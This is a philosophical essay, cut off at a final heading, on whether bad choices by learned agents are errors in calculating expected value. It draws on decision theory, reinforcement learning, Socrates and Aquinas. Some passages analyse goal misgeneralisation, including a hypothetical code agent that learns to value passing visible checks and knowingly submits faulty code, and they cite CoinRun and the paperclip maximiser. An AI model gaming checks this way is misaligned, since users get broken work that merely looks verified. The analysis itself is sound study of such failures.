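# Do bad choices by learned agents reduce to errors in calculating expected value?

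## What the question asks, and a worked case of a bad choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. The standard answer is that the agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add these up for each action, and take the action with the highest total. An agent may get the probabilities, the values, or the sum wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such errors account for every bad choice. Some have held that they do, and that nobody who saw clearly what was best would do anything else. Others think an agent can see clearly what is best and still do something worse.

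The same question now comes up about learned agents, meaning systems whose way of choosing comes from training or experience and not from rules that someone wrote out. There it has a practical side. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, point out that a wrong picture of the situation, a wrong preference and a failure to act on either can look alike from outside while needing different repairs. Better information does nothing for an agent that was well informed all along. (They use words like "belief" and "preference" for things they can measure in a program, with no suggestion that the program experiences anything. That is a sensible way to take such words whenever the agent is a machine.)

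### Expected utility and the untested code

A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, for an act $A$, as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. "Expected value" is another name for the same quantity.

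Suppose an agent has just finished a piece of code. It can submit the code now or test it first. The probability that the code contains a fault is 0.2. Submitting is worth 10 if there is no fault and −50 if there is one. Testing takes time but catches any fault, so it is worth 8 for certain. Then

$$EU(\text{submit}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-50) = -2, \qquad EU(\text{test}) = 8.$$

Submitting is the bad choice, by a margin of 10. Decision theorists call that margin the regret of the action, meaning the value lost by taking it instead of the best one available. Submitting is a bad choice even when the agent gets lucky. Four times in five the code is fine, and an agent that submitted ends up 2 better off than if it had tested.

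The best choice depends on the sizes of the utilities, not only their order. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If "dry but carrying an umbrella" has a utility of 5, "wet" 0 and "dry with free hands" 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4. So an agent can rank every outcome correctly and still choose wrongly because it misjudges how much worse one outcome is than another.

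### How an agent learns to choose

The discussion so far leaves open where the numbers come from, and whether a given agent has any. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, which training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and classes this as an instance of maximising expected utility. But this is the goal of the training, and the two families of methods that pursue it leave rather different things inside the agent.

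Value-based methods estimate what each action is worth and then take the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, one such method, the agent keeps a number $Q$ for each action in each situation. For a choice that ends the task, like the one about the code, the update after each try is

$$Q(\text{submit}) \leftarrow Q(\text{submit}) + \eta\,[\,r - Q(\text{submit})\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\eta$ is a small step size. Start at 0 with a step size of 0.1. A clean submission moves the estimate to 1, and a faulty one after that drags it down to −4.1. Over many tries it hovers around −2, while the estimate for testing settles at 8, and the agent tests. If this agent submits because its estimate for submitting is too high, then "it got the expected value wrong" is a literal description of what happened.

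Policy-based methods adjust the policy itself. In *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, Godin (2026) describes the classic example, REINFORCE, which runs an episode to the end and changes the policy's parameters according to the total reward, without constructing a value function. He argues that the same description fits deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to rebalance a portfolio to limit a trader's losses. The network does not estimate the value of its possible actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why people build agents this way. Picking the action with the highest value works well when the actions form a short list, but many real systems need continuous or structured actions.

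The language model DeepSeek-R1 is a product of this approach. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. The formula uses no learned estimate of value.

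It is instructive to put the code agent through this. Take groups of four attempts, two submissions and two tests, and leave aside GRPO's further terms, which limit how far the policy moves. If one submission has a fault, the rewards are 10, −50, 8 and 8. The two submissions then score −1.10 between them, and training pushes against submitting. But with probability 0.64 neither submission has a fault. The rewards are then 10, 10, 8 and 8, each submission scores +1, and training pushes the other way. Dividing by the standard deviation has shrunk a disaster to roughly the size of a small win. Averaged over all such groups, the submissions score about +0.85, so training favours the worse action. (With sixteen attempts per group, the number DeepSeek-AI used, and eight of each kind, the average push turns against submitting, because most groups then contain a fault.)

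An agent with that history would submit its code out of something like habit. The agent might have no estimate of how likely a fault is or how much harm one would do. The mistake would then lie in the training, and it would be wrong to say that the agent miscalculated, because it would not have made the calculation at all.

However, many policy-based methods are actor-critic methods, which train an estimator of value (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). A policy may also learn information about value without being explicitly trained to. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activations whether the model would end up with a correct answer. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. In a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, they then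 set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Recall of facts barely changed.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may overlap with ones that simply have large activations. They also decoded only a forecast of success from the model's present position, and a system could have such a forecast without using it to compare its options. So an agent trained by a policy-based method may well represent value, but one would have to check each agent to find out whether it chooses by value.

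### Five routes to the same bad choice

In the earlier example, the true probability of a fault is 0.2, and the true values of submitting and testing are −2 and 8. The agent that submits could have arrived at that choice in at least five ways.

1. It believes that the probability of a fault is 0.02. Submitting then comes out at $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-50) = 8.8$, which beats 8. Any belief below one in thirty would have the same effect.
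2. It has the probability right but values a faulty submission at +5. Submitting comes out at $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$. This agent still puts a faulty submission last, below testing, so asking it to rank the outcomes would turn up nothing wrong.
3. It has the right probability and the right values, and looks only at the likeliest outcome. The code is probably fine, a clean submission is worth 10, and 10 beats 8.
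4. It computes −2 and 8, judges that testing is better, and submits.
5. It computes −2 and 8 and resolves to test. When the moment comes it drops the resolution and submits.

Philosophers have found route 4 the hardest to make sense of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) uses "better judgement" for an agent's own conclusion about which option is best, all things considered. That judgement can be mistaken, as it is on route 1, where the agent follows its better judgement and still chooses badly. Weakness of will, or akrasia, is free and intentional action against one's better judgement. Socrates denied that it ever happens and attributed apparent cases to mistakes in measuring goods, while Donald Davidson was certain that it happens but found it puzzling how it could.

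Route 5 is a separate case only if the agent abandons its resolution while its beliefs and values stay the same. If it decides at the last minute that a fault is unlikely after all, it has acquired a false belief, and the case belongs under route 1. Richard Holton reserves the term "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too readily, which need not involve acting against one's better judgement.

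Medieval philosophers debated the same link between judgement and action in terms of two powers of the soul, the intellect and the will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will* describes the intellect as the capacity to think and know, and the will as the capacity that moves a person to act. Intellectualists held that choice follows the intellect's judgement, so a bad choice points to a defect in that judgement. Voluntarists held that the will can choose against the intellect's judgement, as the twelfth-century abbot Bernard of Clairvaux insisted.

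Ordinary reinforcement learning has a simple mechanical analogue of route 4. Murphy describes a rule called ε-greedy, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with some small probability ε, picks an action at random. If ε is 0.1 and the agent has perfect estimates of −2 and 8, it will still submit in 5% of cases. This isn't weakness of will, because a random draw isn't an intentional act, and designers include the randomness on purpose so that the agent keeps learning about actions it would otherwise neglect. But the example refutes one quick argument for the view that all bad choices are calculation errors, which is that a system that chooses by value must choose what it values most. This agent estimates values and selects an action in separate steps, and its estimates don't fully determine its selection.

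### The narrow claim and the wide claim

"Bad choices are errors about expected value" can mean two things. The narrow claim is that every bad choice comes from a false belief or a faulty computation of expected utility. The wide claim allows one more source, a wrong valuation. Applied to the code example, they come apart like this:

| Route to submitting | Submitting and testing, as the agent reckons them | Value lost by its own beliefs and values | Narrow claim | Wide claim |
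|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False belief | 8.8 and 8 | 0 | covers it | covers it |
| 2. Wrong valuation | 9 and 8 | 0 | leaves it out | covers it |
| 3. Faulty computation | 10 and 8 | 10 | covers it | covers it |
| 4. Action against better judgement | −2 and 8 | 10 | leaves it out | leaves it out |
| 5. Dropped resolution | −2 and 8 | 10 | leaves it out | leaves it out |

The column of losses shows what Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap, which is the expected value of the best action, given the agent's own estimated beliefs and values, minus the expected value of the action it took. The gap separates an agent that acts sensibly on bad inputs from one that acts badly on good inputs. But an agent that miscalculates expected value and one that calculates it correctly and ignores the result both score 10, so a measured gap can't settle whether bad choices are all errors of calculation.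 The inputs are also estimates. Okcu and colleagues decode beliefs from activations and infer values from past choices, and they say that neither amounts to direct access.

To refute the wide claim, someone has to produce a real case of route 4 or route 5, which would show that a non-calculative element (something other than a belief, a valuation or a computation from them) sometimes helps to settle a choice. A defender of the claim will reply that such cases are misdescribed. Perhaps the agent that "judged" testing better had only repeated what other people think, or perhaps its estimate changed just before it acted. Such replies are sometimes true, but the defender needs one to be true in every case.

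The wide claim has content only if we could find out an agent's values, at least in principle, apart from the choice in dispute. Many decision theorists treat utility as a measure of preference. If we go further and read preference directly off choice, then the agent that submits must prefer submitting, route 4 is impossible, and the wide claim is true by definition. It would then explain nothing, because no conceivable behaviour would count against it.

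The two claims are harder to separate than they look in the table. If the agent on route 2 values a faulty submission at +5 because it expects few users to run into the fault, it has a false belief about consequences, and the narrow claim covers the case. Route 2 is distinct only if the agent knows everything that will follow from the fault and minds it less than it should.

"Than it should" implies a standard, which could be the agent's own values or the right values. On route 2, submitting is bad only by the right values, since the agent gets what it wants. On the other four routes, the agent does worse by its own values than it would have done by testing, whether or not it notices. Expected utility theory doesn't by itself determine which standard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the usual approach a minimal account of rationality that sets aside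 which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The formula works equally well with objective readings, and the philosopher John Broome, for example, takes utilities to measure what is in fact better.

For machines, the outside standard is usually what the designer or user wanted. Murphy shows how the two standards can differ with Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that is rewarded for making paperclips and turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because the user forgot to specify any limits. Judged by its reward, the agent has done nothing wrong. The code agent's +5 might similarly come from an automatic checker that rewarded any submission that ran, although training uses reward to shape behaviour and the trained agent need not value what it was rewarded for. Unlike the narrow claim, the wide claim therefore requires an account of what makes a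 valuation wrong.

Failures measured against an outside standard also differ in how steady they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same models on the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of the models' error that came from variance. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance as incoherence. The measurement is useful, but it does not distinguish between the five routes. An agent whose estimate of the fault varies between 0.02 and 0.2 across runs will submit on some runs and test on others. This is variance, yet all of its bad choices come from false beliefs. An agent that computes −2 and 8 and submits every time shows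 pure bias, even though nothing is wrong with its objective.

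## The view that every bad choice is an error about value

In *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Plato has Socrates argue that a man who seems to give in to pleasure has simply made a mistake about how much good and bad his action would bring. Most people think instead that a man can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something worse because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates' argument is a good place to start because he is unusually open about what he has to assume.

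### Socrates and the art of measurement

Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, describes the argument as a reductio, in which Socrates derives something ridiculous from his opponents' own beliefs. Socrates begins by asking what makes a pleasure bad. Drinking too much is pleasant at the time, and his opponents call it bad because disease and poverty come later. But they can find nothing wrong with disease and poverty except that these hurt and get in the way of other pleasures. People also call surgery and military service good, although both hurt, because of the health and wealth that follow. Since his opponents can't name any standard besides pleasure and pain, they are committed to thinking that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil.

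If "pleasure" and "the good" name the same thing, one can replace the other. "He did what he knew to be bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew to be bad because the good overcame him". Socrates imagines a questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would have done nothing wrong. So "overcome" can only mean that he accepted a larger evil in return for a smaller good.

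Socrates argues that a pleasure now and a pain later differ only in amount, though an opponent might say they differ in kind. A competent weigher puts near and distant things on the same scales, but people choose badly because things look larger when they are near. Suppose a night's drinking is worth 5 in pleasure and brings 8 in pain the next day, but the pain looks half its size from the evening before. The drinker compares 5 with 4 and drinks. In the morning the pain is its full size and he wishes he hadn't. He needs what Socrates calls an art of measurement, which would keep appearances from misleading him, as a surveyor's instruments do for a distant tower. On this account, being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, which a teacher could cure.

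The drinker's error is a false belief about amounts, so the narrow claim covers it. It differs from discounting, where an agent correctly estimates the later pain but gives it less weight because it comes later.

The substitution works only for pleasure, but the popular list of things said to overpower knowledge also included passion, love and fear. Socrates later defines fear as an expectation of evil, which makes a coward someone with false beliefs about what is dreadful. But this definition assumes the point at issue, and many people are terrified of spiders they know to be harmless.

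The argument has a more serious gap. The drinker took the larger evil for the sake of the smaller good, but this shows that he measured them wrongly only if people always take what they measure as best. Socrates says they do, since it isn't in human nature to go after what one thinks evil in preference to the good. Everyone present agrees, and nobody argues for it. Most decision theorists make a similar assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it does, though some philosophers dispute this.

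Socrates set out to show that knowledge can't lose to pleasure, but by this stage he also denies that anyone acts against what he merely *thinks* is better. His account of measurement supports the first claim much better than the second. A man who has measured his pleasures has no reason to revise his judgment as they get closer, but one who has only judged them by how they look from where he stands will revise his, and may well act in the evening against the opinion he held that morning.

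So the argument doesn't prove that nobody errs willingly, but it shifts some of the burden of proof to anyone who thinks the drinker saw the amounts correctly. They have to name something else that moved him and explain how it did so without changing how the amounts looked.

### Utility built from preferences

Socrates needed pleasure to be the only good so that everything could go on one pair of scales. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can have a single scale while caring about any number of things, as long as its preferences fit together. They considered preferences between gambles, including gambles that yield one outcome for certain, and they imposed four conditions, or axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate some of these with fruit and chocolate:

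1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no attitude to the pair is not.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then it likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
3. **Independence.** Take an agent that prefers an apple to a banana. Offer it one coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. It must prefer the coin with the apple, however the coins are weighted.
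4. **Continuity.** If the agent ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as having *B* for certain.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

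The proof constructs the function. For the agent that had to choose between submitting its code and testing it, the worst outcome, a faulty submission, gets the utility 0, and the best, a clean submission, gets 1. The utility of testing is the chance of a clean submission at which the agent finds submitting exactly as good as testing. With the values used earlier (−50 for a faulty submission, 10 for a clean one and 8 for testing), that chance is 29/30, or about 0.97. Submitting with a 0.2 chance of a fault gets 0.8. Multiplying these utilities by 60 and subtracting 50 gives the original 8 and −2.

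In this construction, the agent's preferences determine its utilities. Testing has a utility of 0.97 because of where the agent is indifferent between testing and submitting. The error view can therefore define error without facts about what is really good. If an agent is indifferent when the risk of a fault is one in thirty but prefers to submit when the risk is one in five, no single utility function fits its preferences as long as the outcomes stay the same, so it has gone wrong by its own standards. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two preferences is the mistake, though, and an observer may be tempted to redescribe the outcomes until a utility function fits again.

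The axioms also imply that an agent whose preferences satisfy them, and who acts on those preferences, never chooses an option that it expects to be worse by its own utilities. Its choices can be bad only by some other standard, or because its probabilities are wrong.

The theorem also doesn't establish that anything inside the agent calculates expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that we can represent someone as having probabilities and utilities from the claim that they really have them. Several philosophers have pointed out that the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent breaks the laws of probability and fails to maximise expected utility. This matters for agents that learned a policy directly, because their choices might satisfy every axiom through well-trained habit rather than by calculating expected utility.

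One argument that it is a mistake to choose an action with less than the maximum expected value appeals to the long run. Over a great many independent repetitions, the average result of an action is almost certain to be close to its expected value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is not much help to someone deciding whom to marry. The argument is better for a program that submits code thousands of times, as long as its faults are independent of each other, which they are not if they all come from one bad habit.

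The axioms are open to dispute. Warren Quinn imagined a person attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000 and only turns upwards. For each step up, the person receives $10,000 and the pain increases by an amount too small to feel. At every setting it seems reasonable to take the money and go up one. But setting 1,000 is agony, and perhaps no sum could make it better than setting 0. The person seems to judge each step correctly and still ends up in a terrible position.

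Socrates would reply that a difference too small to feel can still be greater than zero, and that a person who measured would count a thousand small pains and stop in time. This reply is convincing if a person can be in more pain than they notice. Those who think a pain is exactly as bad as it feels will find it much less convincing, and for them this will be a case in which a series of correct judgements leads to a bad result.

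### Whether a reward can express every goal

The counterpart of this view in reinforcement learning is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004. The hypothesis is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If this is true, an agent that pursues a goal badly always falls short in expected reward, so there is always a quantity it could have got wrong. Murphy remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and Bowling and colleagues worked out in detail how it does.

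They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, a history being a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step could simply be the utility that the step adds. But that reward would depend on everything that had gone before, and to compute it the agent would need a complete memory. Researchers normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. That takes a fifth axiom. Put the same step $t$ at the front of two histories. The strength of the agent's preference between them must then stay the same or shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends on the step alone. Utility then has the form

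$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it and $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given their way of making the hypothesis precise, it holds for Markov rewards if and only if preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Some ordinary goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid whose task is to keep moving in any one direction. No Markov reward makes the four ways of doing this better than every other policy. The paper also describes a simpler case, in which an agent passes through two rooms and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. It should press different buttons in the two rooms, in either order. Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies (1 then 2, and 2 then 1) optimal,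 with a total of $M$ each. Together they collect $2M$ and use each button once in each room. The two forbidden policies (1 then 1, and 2 then 2) also use each button once in each room, so together they collect $2M$ as well. Neither can exceed $M$, since $M$ is the maximum, so both must equal $M$. The forbidden policies are therefore optimal too, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from the acceptable ones.

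Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom because the value of a button in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first. The usual remedy is to count the earlier press as part of the agent's present situation. This preserves the hypothesis but requires more memory, and it does not weaken the error view.

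Goals that include a limit are harder to accommodate. Suppose the code agent is to work as fast as possible while keeping the expected share of faulty submissions to at most one in ten. Submitting at once scores 10 for speed, and testing scores 8. Submitting at once breaks the limit because one such submission in five has a fault, so testing is preferable. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent has to test or is free to choose. If it plans to submit at once when free to choose, its fault rate is 0.1, which is within the limit, and its average score is 9. If it plans to test, its score is 8. Submitting at once is now preferable, although the only change is a chance of having to test, which is the same under both plans. Independence forbids this reversal, and Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form. The agent has made no mistake. Its goal is sensible, but no single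 utility function describes it. A defender of the error view can accept this, since such an agent can still choose badly by miscalculating its speed or its fault rate, but must give up the idea that expected utility is always the right standard.

Some goods may not be comparable. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that there may be no good answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more or less good than that of a happy libertine. If there is no answer, someone who picks one of these lives hasn't measured wrongly, because there was nothing to measure. The joke in *Protagoras* also fails if honour and pleasure are different goods with no common scale, because there is then nothing ridiculous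 in saying that pleasure overcame a man who knew he was acting dishonourably.

Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns an agent's goals, not its conduct. When critics cite experiments on human irrationality against it, Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. The reply is fair, but it means the hypothesis can't show that agents always do what they judge best. It shows at most that, for goals of the right form, there is such a thing as judging correctly.

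### Two ways in which learned agents misjudge value

A learned agent can overestimate value even if each of its estimates is right on average. Take two actions that are both really worth 0, and suppose that the agent's estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Neither estimate is biased. But an agent that chooses by value looks at the higher of the two, and the higher one is −1 only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected maximum is

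$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times(-1) = 0.5.$$

With $n$ such actions the probability is $1 - 2^{1-n}$, which is already 0.94 for five actions. The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck.

This overestimation matters when an agent compares a situation full of uncertain options with one whose value it knows. If it raised every option equally, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose the agent can stop and collect 0.3, or go on to a choice between the two worthless actions. In Q-learning, the estimate for an action that leads to a further choice moves towards the reward received plus the highest estimate available at that choice. As long as those estimates keep fluctuating between +1 and −1, the agent will value going on at about 0.5, so it will go on and give up the 0.3. The error also spreads to earlier decisions, because their estimates are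 based on the inflated figure.

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called double Q-learning. The agent keeps two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to find the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. The action may have looked best through luck, but the luck doesn't carry over to the second set, whose estimate for it is still 0 on average. This is an unusually clear case of Socrates' art of measurement, because the agent had systematically overestimated some values and a better way of measuring them corrected its choice without changing its goals.

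In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the training reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong objective, because the wrong objective and the right one led to the same behaviour during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

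The paperclip maximiser went wrong because the user left something out of the reward. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, as intended, but running to the end of the level earned just as much, so nothing in training discouraged that objective.

The code agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose training rewards it only for code that works, and in training the code works whenever it passes a short list of visible checks. The agent may come to value passing the checks. Later it has a program that passes them all but has a fault they don't cover. It submits the program, and may do so knowing about the fault.

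The runner's failure in CoinRun could be explained in three ways. The runner may want to reach the right-hand end. It may instead want the coin and falsely expect to find it where it always was, in which case its mistake falls under the narrow claim. Or it may have learned a habit of moving right and have no objective in any interesting sense. The term *goal* misgeneralisation favours the first explanation, but ruling out the other two would require evidence beyond the failure itself.

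### When it pays to stop calculating

Overestimation is the sort of error that an agent would be better off without. But some errors are too expensive to remove. In the 1950s Herbert Simon objected to the picture of a chooser who surveys every option and works out the consequences of each. People have limited time and limited heads, he argued, and they commonly search until they find something good enough. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed the thought in their 2020 work on resource-rational analysis. They ask which way of thinking an agent should use, given what thinking costs it. Leaving out some detail, the best procedure $h$ is the one that maximises

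$$E[\,u(\text{the action that } h \text{ leads to})\,] - E[\,\text{cost of running } h\,].$$

The agent that looked only at the most likely outcome lost 10 by submitting. If this shortcut leads to the same choice as the full calculation in 99 tasks out of 100, calculating in full gains an average of 0.1 per decision. If each full calculation uses time worth 0.5, the agent does better to use the shortcut every time and accept an occasional loss of 10.

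If calculating takes time and effort, we should expect even capable agents to go wrong regularly, and in predictable places. This helps the error view, because one reason to doubt that bad choices are miscalculations is that people who can calculate make them so regularly. Socrates never asks how much time and effort the art of measurement takes, though a man who stopped to measure every pleasure might be worse off than one who didn't and sometimes drank too much.

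This defence also changes what the view implies. The agent's choice was bad and the value it relied on was wrong, so the narrow claim still covers the case. But there was nothing wrong with how the agent decided, given its limits, and an engineer who made it calculate in full would lower its score. The defence also depends on independent evidence about how much effort further thought takes. Without that evidence, one could excuse any foolish choice by supposing that further thought would have taken slightly more effort than it was worth.

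### The agent with the wrong objective

None of this helps with the agent that submits because it values a faulty submission at +5. It calculates correctly, and more time to think would only confirm the result. The same goes for the agent that came out of training wanting to pass the visible checks. If bad choices are errors of belief or calculation, it is unclear what error either agent has made.

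The narrow claim can cover these cases only if "a faulty submission is worth +5" is itself a false belief. That requires a fact about what a faulty submission is worth, and the agent's valuation has to be a belief about that fact. Socrates could consistently say this because he thought value was an amount of pleasure. Someone who rated a pleasure too highly was therefore wrong in the same way as someone who misjudged the length of a stick. On his view a wrong valuation is a false belief, so the narrow and wide claims are equivalent.

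Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can't be the value that a bad choice gets wrong, because they summarise what the agent prefers, and the +5 does that accurately. John Broome's objective reading of utility looks more promising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it. If he is right, an agent can be wrong about which thing is better. But an agent can prefer an outcome without having any opinion on whether a rational person would prefer it.

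An agent may choose badly because it has false beliefs about what its designer wants, but this doesn't explain every bad choice. Suppose that the code agent wants to do whatever its designer wants, and thinks that this means passing the checks. If it learns that the designer wants code that works, it will start to test, so its earlier choice was an ordinary mistake. Now suppose that it simply wants to pass the checks. It can accept everything it is told about the designer's wishes and carry on as before, because it was never trying to fulfil them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's own for a related reason: the preferences that a reward expresses may belong to someone other than the agent that maximises it.

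Even a fact about value would not be enough to give Socrates the cure he wanted for bad choices. His art of measurement works on the drinker because the drinker already wants as much pleasure and as little pain as he can get, so correcting his calculation changes his choice. If an agent has no desire for the thing it is told about, the information will not change its choice, however true it is. The narrow claim therefore requires both a fact about value and a desire, shared by every agent, for what is in fact valuable. Thomas Aquinas, who also attributed every bad choice to an error, thought that human beings share such a desire, a natural desire for happiness. Nothing in how training works ensures that a learned agent has one. For learned agents, then, the narrow claim is false as a general thesis, and only the wide claim could still be true.

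## Aquinas and the medieval case for an error behind every bad choice

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) thought everyone wants to be happy, and people choose badly because they are mistaken about what happiness consists in or how to reach it. The hard cases for him are people who give in to temptation while knowing better and people who do wrong calmly and on purpose, because they seem least mistaken.

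### What both sides accepted

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medieval philosophers who wrote that the intellect judges or the will chooses were using shorthand for what a person does by means of those powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Godfrey of Fontaines* reports that Aquinas and most thinkers of the following decades took the will to be a "rational appetite", which responds to what a person understands to be good, rather than to what the senses pick up, as hunger does. On this view, people can want only what they already have some idea of, and they want it because it seems good to them in some respect.

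This rules out wanting something bad purely because it is bad. A thief wants money, which is a good thing to have. But it doesn't follow that every bad choice is an error, because the thief may also see that leaving the money would be better. Both courses then seem good to him in some respect, and the shared model doesn't settle whether he has to take the one he judges better. Philosophers argued about this most fiercely from the late 1260s to the early 1300s, according to *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2009). Both sides agreed that human beings are free, but they disagreed about whether that freedom comes ultimately from the intellect or from the will.

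### How a choice comes about, according to Aquinas

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* illustrates Aquinas's account with a woman who sees a poster for a holiday in Rome. She thinks the trip would be nice and wishes she could go. Nothing prevents her, so she forms an intention to go. She then deliberates about how to get to the airport and finds that a bus and a taxi would both work. She judges the taxi better because the bus would be crowded, so she chooses the taxi and raises her arm to hail one.

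Aquinas distinguishes up to twelve steps in such a sequence, though he doesn't think people consciously go through them all. The important one here is the step from judging the taxi better to choosing it. He says that choice is materially an act of the will but formally an act of reason, which means roughly that the will supplies the wanting and the judgement determines what is wanted. The scholar Daniel Westberg warns against reading this as two decisions, a judgement by the intellect and then a decision by the will about whether to follow it. On his reading, the will naturally tends towards whatever the person has judged good.

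Aquinas nevertheless insists that people choose freely. He distinguishes between whether a power acts at all (its "exercise") and what it does when it acts (its "specification"). Kristinsson explains in *The Rationalist of Aquino* that the will moves itself and the other powers, including the intellect, so a person can refrain from choosing or stop thinking about a subject. The intellect provides the object, and so determines what the person wants if they want anything. Aquinas makes the same distinction in question 6 of *De malo*, his disputed questions on evil, where he calls the will the efficient cause of its own movement. The good the person has understood gives that movement its form, as a plan gives form to a house.

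Happiness is the one object that leaves no room for choice. It has no bad side, so a person who thinks about it can't want its opposite, although they are still free to think about something else. Andrews stresses in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo* that Aquinas still counts this necessary desire as the person's own, because nothing outside forces it on them.

Everything else that people choose in this life falls short in some way. The taxi is comfortable but expensive, and the traveller could have thought mainly about the expense. Aquinas also gives the example of an architect whose decision to build a house does not settle whether it should be round or square. A general aim can be carried out in many ways, and none of them is so good that a person has to judge in its favour.

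This shows that the traveller could have judged differently but, as Kristinsson points out, not that she could have chosen differently once she had judged. If her will has no preferences besides a general one for the good, and no information besides what her intellect provides, it is hard to see what could make her take the bus while she still thinks the taxi better. So Aquinas's freedom over particular goods is compatible with the view that bad choices come from bad judgements. It also helps to explain how people who all want happiness can reach such different judgements.

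### The weak-willed person's two arguments

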